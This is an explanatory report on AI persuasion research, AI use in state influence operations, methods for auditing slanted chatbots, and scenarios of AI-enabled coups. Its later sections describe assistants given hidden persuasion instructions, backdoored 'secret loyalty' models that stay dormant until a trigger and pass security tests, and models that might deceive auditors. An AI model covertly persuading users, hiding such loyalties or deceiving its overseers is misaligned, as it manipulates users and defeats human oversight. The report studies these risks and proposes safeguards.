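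Most of the change in opinion fades. In the 2025 British study, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month, and about a third did in the American election study. When researchers in the expert contest went back to participants after five to ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. After four and a half months, they could no longer detect any effect on donations.

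The 1.9 points that remain after a single conversation are still notable, and repeating the conversation might maintain or increase the effect. Nobody has tested that with open persuasion over many months. The preprint *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found that AI conversations made people less confident in their views for up to 21 days but did not make them more confident. If that holds generally, AI would be better at spreading doubt than building loyalty.

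### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

In all the studies so far, the participants had a conversation about the issue because the researchers arranged it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested what happens when a chatbot has to wait for the subject to come up. They built an assistant with web search, voice input and the other usual features, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for the next eight:

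- 1,422 people used an assistant with hidden instructions to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It could raise the idea only where it fitted naturally, at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two.
- 1,106 people used the same assistant without those instructions.
- 632 people also used the ordinary assistant, but at the end they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

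Hidden persuasion moved people 1 point towards the chatbot's side on a proposal to pay every adult $1,500 a month, while the open conversation moved them 21 points. The 1-point estimate is very uncertain (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), so the true effect on this question alone could be zero. A more precise score combining three questions showed a shift of 0.034 standard deviations from hidden persuasion, about a tenth of the 0.36 from the open conversation. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary.)

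One reason is that the subject seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the first group had seen a mention of basic income. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the assistant, and by the end 60% had seen one. But the estimated effect on people who received an argument was only twice the group's average, still about a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The hidden arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words compared with 212 in the open conversation. People whose habits gave the assistant more openings received more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest openings, but their opinions moved no further.

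The timing of the measurements makes the gap look larger than it is. Kalla and co-authors measured the open conversation's effect as soon as it ended, while many people in the hidden-persuasion group had last seen an argument days or weeks earlier. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for persuasion within the previous 24 hours, hidden persuasion had a little over a quarter of the open conversation's effect. These people may differ from the rest, so this is only a rough correction. The team did not measure how much of the 21 points lasted, because it cancelled a planned follow-up.

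People who used the persuasive assistant were slightly more likely than those who used an ordinary one to call it biased or think it was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. Consent forms had warned everyone that they might see persuasive material, which may have made them more alert than ordinary customers. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, found that a chatbot persuades less when people think it is politically biased, so a company that made its assistant argue harder could lose influence as well as users.

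### When the subject is already on the screen

A smaller test in the same project gave a different result. In the third week, before the main experiment began, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with the assistant, which had hidden instructions to present social media favourably to half of them. Opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations, almost half the effect of the open conversation about basic income, and 60% of the shift remained three weeks later. The instructions were as secret as in the main experiment, but here everyone discussed the subject.

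Experiments with writing assistants have found similar effects. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes a study in which Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Those who used an assistant that suggested phrases favouring one side were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with that side, and more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

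*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) found similar effects among 2,582 people, most of whom did not realise the suggestions were biased. The shift was about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, and warnings did little to reduce it. The open conversation about basic income moved people by almost the same amount, also on a five-point scale. The issues and participants differed, but influence that people don't notice is clearly not always weak.

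*Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) extended this to decisions. Participants chatted with a liberal, conservative or neutral model, without knowing which, and the slant could influence their political choices. Here too, the task required them to engage with politics.

Hidden influence therefore seems to depend heavily on whether people bring up the subject themselves, and they rarely do. In one week of September 2026, six weeks before the American midterm elections, about 0.5% of US conversations with Anthropic's Claude concerned elections or voting. At that rate, someone who had ten conversations a week would discuss an election about once every 20 weeks. Only about 0.01% of conversations asked for a voting recommendation. Kalla and co-authors note that people who raise politics are also likely to have the firmest views.

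### The secret test on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested covert persuasion on people who had not agreed to take part in a study. They used AI to write comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where members post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A member whose view changes awards the successful commenter a "delta".

According to the researchers' summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), 17% of ordinary AI comments and 18% of AI comments tailored to the poster earned a delta, which forum members award when a comment changes their view. About 3% of comparable human comments did. For the tailored comments, one model guessed the poster's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments. The researchers wrote that no forum member said they suspected AI had written the comments.

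These rates are less solid than they look:

- The AI commented on 1,061 posts, but the analysis covers only 478, because the researchers dropped posts that someone later deleted. The Decoder reports 137 deltas from 1,783 comments in all, or about 8%.
- Members come to the forum to hear opposing arguments, and a delta can reward an interesting point. Nobody checked what the posters believed a week later.
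- The human comments came from whoever chose to reply, while the AI wrote 16 drafts for each post and entered the best one. The comparison therefore mixes the quality of the writing with the amount of effort.
- Some AI accounts invented personal histories. They posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, and some of their success may have come from the false identity.

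The ethical problems were worse. The researchers had not asked for consent, and they knew the forum banned AI comments. They apologised but argued that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule, and that disclosure would have made the study impossible. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the information scientist Casey Fiesler, who called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended the project, calling the risks minimal.

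Reddit threatened legal action, and the university then said the results would remain unpublished, as reported in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The university also promised stricter ethics reviews, according to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*. Outsiders therefore have only the summary, which is decent evidence that AI accounts can pass as human in a busy forum for months, but weak evidence about how many minds they changed.

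### What paid experiments leave out

The Reddit experiment had a real audience, but nearly all the others paid people to take part. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, distinguish receiving a message from accepting it. A participant who has agreed to chat for 14 minutes has already received the message, whereas only 1.7% of the voters targeted by the American campaign that Tadepalli describes replied to its chatbot. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, add that most research ignores whether people regard AI outreach as legitimate, which could affect how they see the campaign behind it.

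Researchers also tend to choose issues on which opinions can move. Kalla's team picked basic income because few Americans have firm views on it, and expected smaller effects on a more polarised issue. The American election study supports that expectation, since opinions on Trump and Harris moved much less than opinions on psychedelic drugs in Massachusetts.

Participants also usually hear only one side. In a referendum, opponents would reply, and their reply might be the last thing a voter reads. That reply could make an effect that would otherwise last a month disappear within days.

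Some omissions may make AI look weaker than it is. Most experiments involve one conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot, while real users may trust an assistant they have relied on for years. Kalla's team deliberately kept its hidden instructions mild and did not train the models to persuade, though a determined government might. The team also studied only one topic. A government could slant answers on many related topics, though that would give outside auditors more chances to notice.

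### From one person to a population

The referendum example in which a campaign reached 20% of voters used invented numbers. Experiments supply some real ones for the same kind of calculation:

population shift = share reached × effect × share that persists

Suppose half of a country's voters use a secretly slanted assistant that has the 1-point effect Kalla's team measured, and the effect doesn't fade. Support for the side the assistant favors rises by 0.5 × 1 × 1, or 0.5 points. Now suppose another campaign persuades 5% of voters to have an open conversation that has a 21-point effect, and 40% of that effect lasts until the vote. Support rises by 0.05 × 21 × 0.4, or 0.42 points. The conversation's initial effect per person is 21 times as large, but it raises support less overall because few people take part and most of the effect fades.

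| Campaign | Share reached | Effect (points) | Share that persists | Population shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden, no fading | 50% | 1 | 100% | 0.5 |
| Hidden, vote 5 to 10 months later | 50% | 1 | 14% | 0.07 |
| Open, vote a month later | 5% | 21 | 40% | 0.42 |
| Open, vote 5 to 10 months later | 5% | 21 | 14% | 0.15 |
| Open, with the 1.7% response rate | 1.7% | 21 | 40% | 0.14 |

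Only the effects come from the experiment on basic income. The 50% and 5% are assumptions. So is the idea that a hidden effect would not fade at all, which might be realistic if the assistant kept repeating its arguments until voting day. The 40% comes from the British study's one-month follow-up, and the 14% from the later follow-up to the expert contest. Both figures come from open conversations about other issues.

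In the hidden rows, "reached" means using the slanted assistant. The 1-point effect already averages in the 40% of users who never saw an argument, so multiplying by 60% would adjust for them twice. At 50% reach, the effect's confidence interval translates to a range from a loss of 0.8 points to a gain of almost 1.9. On the more precise three-question score, hidden persuasion had about a tenth of the open effect. That suggests an effect nearer 2 points per user, which would double the first result to about 1 point.

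Half a point can decide a very close vote. In Colombia's 2016 referendum on a peace agreement with the FARC guerrillas, the No side won by about 50.2% to 49.8%, and half a point more for Yes would have reversed the result. The same shift would not have changed the outcome of Britain's referendum on EU membership that year, which ended at 52% to 48%. An operator usually can't know in advance how close a vote will be. For slower aims, such as making a rival's public less willing to defend an ally, a half-point shift would be indistinguishable from the ordinary movement of opinion polls.

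### Does persuasion grow with capability?

The estimates would change if AI became much more persuasive, and it has improved relative to people. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2021 system built for debating that could not match professional debaters, and a 2023 review that found AI no more persuasive than humans on average. By 2026, general-purpose models were beating world champions.

The link with model size is weaker. In the 2025 British study, a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with a gain of 1.59 points. At that rate, doubling the average effect of 9.4 points would take nearly a million times as much computing power. The researchers found no reliable link with size among models whose final training was done by companies using their own private methods. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in this final training were 3.5 points apart,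 more than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

Persuasiveness also varies widely between developers' newer models. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on 19,145 people. The models outperformed standard campaign advertisements, and Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive. In a trial before the basic income experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 moved opinion by 0.82 standard deviations, compared with 0.56 for the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2. None of these studies included the strongest models of late 2026.

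AI's advantage seems to come from making more claims, which also suggests a limit. In the expert contest, persuasion rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims, so each tripling added a similar amount. An increase from 12 claims to 37 was associated with a gain of about 4 points. Another 4 points would require more than 110 claims in a conversation of about 15 minutes, and few people would read that many. To become far more persuasive, an AI would probably need better arguments or a different approach.

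Sceptics conclude that mass persuasion is a poor way to gain power. Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, writes that the nightmare of AI deciding elections this way "isn't even close", and worries more about a slow loss of trust in institutions. Kalla's team argues that a company would have to push its views openly to have much effect, so users and regulators could see it. Auditors could also ask an assistant the same questions every month and check whether its answers had become more political.

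People who worry about future systems reply that these experiments test a narrow skill. Linch points out that they mainly involve single text conversations. None of the experiments described here measured sustained relationships or movement-building, which Linch also counts as persuasion. An older essay, *Risks from AI persuasion*, argues that time is the main constraint on human persuasion. Friends and partners probably influence people far more than advertisements do, so an AI that spent hours a day with someone could have a large effect without superhuman skill.

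The basic income experiment is some evidence against this, because people who received more arguments did not change their minds more. But even the group with the most opportunities for persuasion averaged fewer than two persuasive conversations per person over eight weeks, so the experiment is a poor test of daily companionship. The topic also stayed obscure. If a war broke out and millions of people asked their assistants every day who had started it, conditions would be more like those in the social media test, where hidden instructions had almost half the effect of open persuasion.

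## What have governments tried so far, and could a large campaign stay hidden?

Experiments show what AI can do once it has someone's attention, but a government that wants to influence people secretly also has to find an audience and avoid getting caught. Several governments have used AI in covert influence campaigns in recent years, and investigators have exposed some of these in detail.

### Plans on paper

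In 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University studied internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese AI company. According to the Vanderbilt Institute of National Security's *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (2026), GoLaxy collects social media data, builds profiles of chosen users and then tries to manipulate them through adaptable AI personas.

GoLaxy had profiles of at least 117 sitting members of Congress and more than 2,000 other prominent Americans, according to Defense One's *Documents detail China's AI-powered propaganda push* (2025). The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) reports that GoLaxy's Taiwan database held 170 detailed files on politicians, entries on nearly 24,000 civic associations and about 23 million household registration records (Taiwan's population is also roughly 23 million).

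There is less evidence about what GoLaxy did with all this. The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025) reports that the documents show influence campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan, and the collection of data on Americans. The company denies supporting Beijing's activities there and says it has no affiliation with any government agency. The claim of no affiliation is hard to reconcile with its founding by the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state institution (The Wire China's *GoLaxy in the News*, 2025). The documents also call for some caution, because GoLaxy sells what it calls an "Intelligent Propaganda System" and has reason to exaggerate.

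China often uses private firms for influence campaigns. The German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) traces this to the Communist Party's belief that party and state institutions could not control online discussion on their own. Hiring a firm lets a government deny involvement, but it also gives more people evidence of the campaign.

The American document that Biddle described lists technology that US Special Operations Command hoped to buy within five to seven years. It includes teams of AI agents that would help the military "control narratives and influence audiences in real time". A spokesman said that humans oversee the command's AI tools and that its online operations do not target Americans. The list shows what the command wanted in 2025, but it does not show that anyone has used such agents. Influence operations linked to the Pentagon had already used fake accounts without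 AI agents. DiResta recounts in *Fewer Bots, More Ads* that researchers reported in 2022 on well over 100 such accounts that Twitter and Meta had removed.

### Text written for AI systems

The pro-Kremlin Pravda network is the largest known attempt to plant text for AI assistants to absorb. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper about training a multilingual model, summarises investigators' findings. In February 2024, the French agency VIGINUM exposed the network of more than 190 websites. The network published over 3.6 million articles that year, so exposure evidently did not stop it.

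In one audit, ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false stories in about a third of their answers. The auditors tested specifically for those stories, so the rate for everyday questions about the war in Ukraine is probably much lower.

TildeOpen's developers filtered the network's sites out of their training data, but blocking known sites solves only part of the problem. In *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), trained coders checked 2,183 search results in nine languages for recurring Russian propaganda narratives. A blocklist missed most of the pages that supported such a narrative, because mainstream sites also carried this material.

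A firm called Piro created the Hanover Institute for Public Policy for the Israeli Government Advertising Agency and received $900,000 from the Israeli government for its work, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots*. The institute, which looked like a new American think tank, began publishing in August 2026. Its site put out at least 100 unsigned reports in little more than a week. Many had titles that sounded like questions to a chatbot, and they used footnotes and statistics, which AI systems tend to favour. Responsible Statecraft ran 12 of the reports through a detection program, which flagged them all as AI-written.

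The website's builders seem to have been in a hurry. The Guardian's *Fake US thinktank set up and funded by Israel* found that the site initially carried a file meant to tell AI systems what the site contained, but the file described a different company that helps businesses get chatbots to cite them.

A small disclaimer at the bottom of the page named the Israeli agency that sponsored Hanover, and American law requires people who do publicity for foreign governments to file their material with the Justice Department. A filing dated 7 August contains the Hanover Institute for Public Policy's *Do the Rothschilds Control the World's Banks?* (2026). But people who get their answer from a chatbot may never see the disclaimer. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1659* records tests in which ChatGPT and Perplexity cited Hanover in reply to neutral questions. An operator can therefore obey a disclosure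 law and still hide the source from many of the people it reaches.

Israel also hired Brad Parscale, a former Trump campaign manager, whose $46.5 million contract includes creating websites to influence chatbots. Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026) describes how his team made nine sites and built a mock AI platform to test which content it would pick up. Text based on solid sources did well in the tests, which discourages fabrication, but a site can still cite accurate facts and omit those that would embarrass its sponsor.

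### What AI companies have caught

AI companies have an unusual inside view of campaigns because they can examine what operators type into their models. In August 2026, OpenAI banned accounts in Russia that were promoting the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel. The institute's "sovereignty index" presented Russia favourably.

ChatGPT played a modest part in this, writing social media posts, while the website relied mostly on plagiarism. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) sampled 36 of the site's articles and found that 34 were copies, including one on migration attributed to a professor of food science. Another article called Germany's "traffic-light" coalition the "Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for a traffic light. OpenAI traced the rest of the operation from the AI-written posts.

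OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two more cases that October. In the first, Russian operatives ran a fake research centre in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the centre's local staff apparently did honest research without knowing who employed them. The operatives used ChatGPT mainly to write progress reports for their superiors.

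One of those reports described a hoax in Peru. The operatives said they had posed as a regional education authority and tricked schools into holding activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one of the events took place. After a Polish news report about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring Bandera's supporters from entering the country, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

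In the second case, the operators of Iranian accounts invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. They also wrote batches of social media comments, but hardly anyone noticed them. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that a few years earlier an Iranian operation would have struggled to write such authentic-sounding articles.

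OpenAI found that both campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". However, the most automated campaigns may not appear in such reports. The AI agents that Frenkel and colleagues describe handled every stage of a campaign, and in most cases the operators had turned off the models' safeguards. If operators run a downloadable model on their own computers, its developer cannot see how they use it.

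### Output and effect

Most of these numbers measure what campaigns produced. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, a review of the evidence, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns but finds it uncertain whether they influence public opinion. In one of DiResta's examples, Iranian state propagandists used Anthropic's Claude to draft doctrine for their influence campaigns, which may have saved them time but does not by itself change anyone's mind.

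Researchers have seldom tried to measure the effects. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reviewed 86 articles and reports on the harms of generative AI to the information environment and found that only nine claimed to measure impact.

One of the best measurements is of Storm-1516, a Russian operation active since 2023. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026) says the group's members are thought to include former employees of the Russian troll factory founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin. Linvill, Patrick Warren and their co-authors studied 11 of its invented stories accusing Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, of corruption. In one, his wife spent a million dollars on Cartier jewellery.

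In the interview that Jackson and Hendrix published, Linvill explained that almost nobody had mentioned Zelenskyy and Cartier together before the story appeared, so the researchers could compare the number of X posts containing both names with the number of all posts about Zelenskyy. On average, a story accounted for 8% of the posts about him in the week after its release.

That is a big share of a worldwide conversation, but it measures attention. Posts that call the Cartier story a lie use the same words as posts by people who believe it, so both are counted, as are posts by the influencers Russia uses to spread the stories. The study does not show how many people thought worse of Zelenskyy afterwards. Linvill argues that changing the conversation can be enough, because politicians may mistake it for public opinion.

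OpenAI rates campaigns on the six-category Breakout Scale, which measures how far a story spreads beyond the accounts that launched it. The Burke Institute reached the lower end of Category 3 because it used several platforms and showed some signs of reaching real audiences. The Russian operation in Latin America reached Category 5, the first that OpenAI had disrupted at that level (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations*, 2026). That rating was based on one politician's public response and is weak evidence of how many voters changed their minds.

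The operators' own figures are no better. The Russians in Latin America took credit for events they had not caused, presumably to impress their superiors. A government that pays for covert influence may therefore know less about the results than outside researchers do.

Other campaigns seem to have achieved very little. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes Chinese accounts that criticised American data centres, which many Americans already complained about. It found no evidence that the accounts' posts spread meaningfully. CREST's *Disinformation*, which looks back at the 2024 elections, found that Americans' direct exposure to influence operations was tiny and found little direct evidence of effects. It adds that operations in war zones are almost completely unstudied.

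### What known campaigns reveal about hidden ones

These are only the campaigns that somebody noticed, so the best-hidden ones would be missing. Suppose investigators have exposed 40 campaigns. If those are 80% of all campaigns, there were 50 in total and 10 are still hidden. If they are 10%, there were 400 and 360 are still hidden. Investigators can't tell from the 40 known cases which is true.

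Choosing which cases to publish adds a second bias. Anthropic says in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. Investigators are more likely to catch careless operators and to publish elaborate schemes, so the public record could make the average campaign look either clumsier or more sophisticated than it is.

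Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by comparing two separate catches, and the same method could estimate how many campaigns stay hidden. Suppose a social media platform finds 30 campaigns and an AI company, working independently, finds 20. If 12 of the AI company's 20 are also on the platform's list, the platform seems to catch about 60% of campaigns. The total would then be about 30 ÷ 0.6 = 50. The two lists together contain 38, which leaves about 12 hidden.

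This estimate is reliable only if the two searches are independent. If both tend to catch the same careless operators, hundreds of careful campaigns could exist without changing the estimate.

The known cases do at least show how long a campaign can last before exposure.

| Campaign | First known activity | Public exposure | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burke Institute | February 2025 | August 2026 | ChatGPT accounts that promoted it |
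| Iranian fake journalists | July 2025 | October 2026 | ChatGPT accounts that polished their articles |
| Peruvian school hoax | May 2026 | October 2026 | Memos that the operators wrote with ChatGPT |
| Hanover Institute | August 2026 | August 2026 | A legal filing and a disclaimer |

Two of the four lasted 15 months or more, long enough to cover most election campaigns. Including campaigns that are still hidden would raise the average. Small operations can stay secret for as long as they need to, but staying small limits what they can achieve.

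None of the exposed campaigns described here demonstrably changed the result of a vote. If 30 other campaigns had secretly done so, and each had a 10% chance of exposure, the chance that none would have come to light is only 4%. If each had a 1% chance of exposure, it rises to 74%. The lack of a known success is therefore reasonable evidence against a large number of hidden successes, unless they are very hard to detect. This evidence is weaker than these figures imply, because proving that a campaign swung a vote is harder than proving that it existed.

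Leaks and archives can correct some of the bias, since they don't depend on an operator making mistakes online. The GoLaxy documents revealed dossiers that the people in them had no way of noticing. Some secrets come out much later. Hybrid CoE's *The impact of Kremlin disinformation* (2024), published long after the Soviet Union ended, discusses how the KGB, its security service, measured the success of its influence operations.

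### Can an audit catch a slanted assistant?

A company that slants its own assistant doesn't need fake accounts, so outsiders have to test the assistant's answers. An auditor could ask about trade disputes between two countries, ask the same questions with the countries' names swapped, and count how many answers in each set favour the first country named. If the assistant is even-handed, the two counts should be about the same.

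The auditor needs more answers to detect a smaller slant. If the true rates are 60% and 50%, about 390 answers in each group give an 80% chance of detecting the slant (the test's "power"), with a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. If the rates are 52% and 50%, the auditor needs about 9,800 answers in each group. That is about 25 times as many, because the gap is a fifth as large and the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap.

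Software can ask that many questions fairly cheaply, but the questions have to be varied, because asking one question 9,800 times reveals a slant only on that question. An auditor who checked 100 topics this way would expect about five false alarms from a perfectly fair assistant. A slant shown only to some users is much harder to find.

Small audits can miss even large slants. In one such audit, the Hanover Institute asked ChatGPT 20 questions about the conspiracy theory that the Rothschild family controls the world's banks, and ChatGPT refuted the theory every time. But a chatbot that endorsed the theory in 14% of its answers would still pass such a test about one time in twenty.

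Published audits suggest that chatbots' answers vary with the language and date of the question. *LLMs as information warriors?* (2024) questioned three American chatbots about Russia's war in Ukraine in English, Russian and Ukrainian, and compared the answers from 2023 and 2024. In English, Perplexity and Microsoft's Copilot mentioned the Kremlin's view more often in 2024 than in 2023. The chatbots sometimes mentioned the view to contradict it, so the increase is not necessarily a pro-Russian slant.

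In Russian, Google's chatbot mentioned the Kremlin's view equally often in both years, but on different subjects. By 2024 it had stopped mentioning that view when asked about the downing of flight MH17 and the referendum in Crimea. An auditor who compared only the totals would have missed this change. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) extends this kind of testing to downloadable models, and treats the language of the question as an "ideological switch". An auditor who tests an assistant only in English could therefore miss the answers people get in the country an operator cares about.

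Auditors can also compare models from rival countries, which are unlikely to take instructions from the same government. If a Chinese and an American model disagree about Taiwan, at least one is slanted, though the comparison can't show which. Agreement is less informative because both models may share a bias. That is probably why *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) and similar projects are useful.

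 They follow models over time, so a sudden change after an update can stand out even if every model started with the same bias.

### Leaks, rival governments and opinion polls

An audit can reveal a slant but not who ordered it, so exposing a campaign usually takes other evidence. NATO's *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* combines technical evidence, such as who runs a website, with the behaviour of accounts and the political context. More capable AI would remove some clues. A good model would not write "Svetofor coalition", which leaves the Russian word for "traffic light" untranslated, and it could give every fake account a different style.

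AI could also help an operator keep a campaign secret by reducing the number of people involved. Suppose each person who knows about it has a 1% chance of leaking it in any year. If 200 people know, the chance of keeping it secret for three years is about 1 in 400. If AI agents do most of the work and only 20 people know, the chance is 55%.

On the other hand, using a company's AI creates records. Linvill said the Russians in Latin America used ChatGPT as a shortcut, and that this helped get them caught. OpenAI has increasingly seen operators use several models (*Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, 2025), which can make each company's records less revealing. Operators can also avoid those records altogether by running a downloadable model themselves.

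Investigators also use AI to detect influence campaigns. Two Six Technologies, a contractor, trained machine-learning models to identify covert Russian and Chinese accounts on X. It found that these accounts now behave more like humans, partly to avoid the platforms' AI detection. Neither side has a clear lead, but fake accounts have to operate in public, so investigators can re-examine old posts as their tools improve. Outsiders have much less to examine when an AI assistant gives its answers in private.

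Rival governments have the means and the motive to expose a campaign. French officials uncovered the Pravda network, and US intelligence noticed the campaigns run by AI agents. But intelligence agencies may stay silent to protect their sources, so the public probably hears about fewer campaigns than the agencies do. Jackson notes that the US government may have dismantled much of its capacity to monitor influence operations. If so, a drop in exposed campaigns could mean only that fewer people are looking for them.

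Opinion polls limit how large a hidden effect could be. Two ordinary polls of 1,000 people each can differ by about 4 points by chance alone, so a small shift could easily go unnoticed. A sudden shift of 10 points would be obvious, and pollsters and politicians would look for a cause, though they might settle on an innocent one, such as a recession.

Exposure can also come too late to matter. In October 2026, the false video about the Texas Senate candidate James Talarico appeared the day after early voting began. The Council on Foreign Relations described how chatbots had repeated the video's claims, but it published this account on 2 November, the day before the election, when many Texans had already voted.

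## Would the state, a small group or the AI itself hold the power?

A president, a general or the head of an AI company could turn a country's AI against the rest of the country, and the AI might not obey any of them. People who expose a covert campaign usually want to know which government ordered it, and scenarios about AI and national power tend to name a country as the winner. Both approaches treat the country as a single actor whose AI does what it wants.

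### How a small group could take power

Even dictators need soldiers to use force, civil servants to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going, and any of these people can refuse. In August 1991, for example, hardliners tried to take power in Moscow but gave up after three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could remove this check by doing the work of people who might refuse.

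They have in mind AI that surpasses top human experts in fields that matter for seizing power, such as weapons development, strategy and cyberattack. They think heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI projects are most likely to use it to attempt a coup, and they think one could happen even in an established democracy. Three features of advanced AI would make a coup easier.

AI workers could be loyal to a single person. A head of state might insist that military AI put the leader's commands above the law, and if robots had replaced the soldiers, no soldiers would be left to refuse illegal orders. Davidson and colleagues expect armed forces to be cautious about such systems but think competition could rush them into adopting the systems. A race with a foreign rival could therefore make a country more powerful internationally while also making it easier for someone inside the country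 to seize control.

Even without robot soldiers, a leader could use loyal AI in the civil service to watch opponents, censor them and produce propaganda, until the leader was strong enough to abolish the remaining limits on executive power. Strikes would lose much of their force if AI could do the strikers' jobs. After the coup, the new ruler could replace even loyal human supporters with AI, since those supporters might otherwise demand something in return.

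Another danger is a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition in an AI system to serve one person or group against its stated purpose. Suppose the head of an AI company has replaced most of the research staff with loyal AIs. The head could tell those AIs to make the next model secretly loyal too, and that model could pass the loyalty on to its successors without any other human knowing. A government might then buy military robots that pass every security test and later take part in a coup.

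Tests could easily miss such a loyalty if it stayed dormant until the AI received a particular signal. If one prompt in a billion contained the signal, a million random test prompts would have only a 0.1% chance of including it. Auditors would do better to examine how the company trained the model and what happens inside it, but they would need access that a guilty company would try to deny them.

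Finally, a few people could keep the best AI for themselves. Officials or company executives with exclusive access to AI that was superhuman at strategy, persuasion and hacking could use it to gain enough influence to stage a coup. As with a first-mover advantage between countries, their advantage would depend on the size of their lead. The leading American laboratories are close to one another in capability, but each has unreleased models stronger than anything the public can use.

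### Safeguards and objections

Davidson and colleagues want AI developers to set and enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share their best models with several outside groups. They want governments to adopt principles for their own use of advanced AI, supervise the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

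Using several suppliers can make a coup harder, but it also raises the chance that at least one system is disloyal. Suppose an army buys from three companies, each of which has an independent 10% chance of supplying a secretly disloyal system. If a coup requires at least two of the three systems, the plotters have a 2.8% chance of getting enough, compared with 10% if the army relied on a single supplier. But the chance that at least one system is disloyal rises to 27%. The army is safer only if one disloyal system cannot do much harm alone. The protection against a coup also weakens if all three companies build on the same downloadable model, since their systems could then share a hidden flaw.

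A coup may be harder than this argument suggests. Armies still consist mostly of people, and replacing them with robots would take years of production that others could observe. The plotters' opponents would probably have capable AI too, unless the plotters had a very large lead. Plotters who replaced human helpers with AI would also have to trust it completely. A model that has learned to deceive auditors might deceive the plotters as well.

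AI could even make coups harder. Soldiers sometimes follow illegal orders because they fear punishment or hope for promotion, but neither would affect a model trained to refuse such orders. If the whole force ran on that model, a plotter could not find a more willing unit. This protection depends on who decides what the model will refuse, which is close to the question Anthropic and the American military took to court in 2026.

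### Anthropic against the Pentagon

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms of use always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI chooses and attacks targets by itself. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that the Pentagon, now officially the Department of War, asked in autumn 2025 to use Claude for "all lawful uses".

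Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law was not written with AI's surveillance capabilities in mind. On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", a label used to exclude suppliers who might sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

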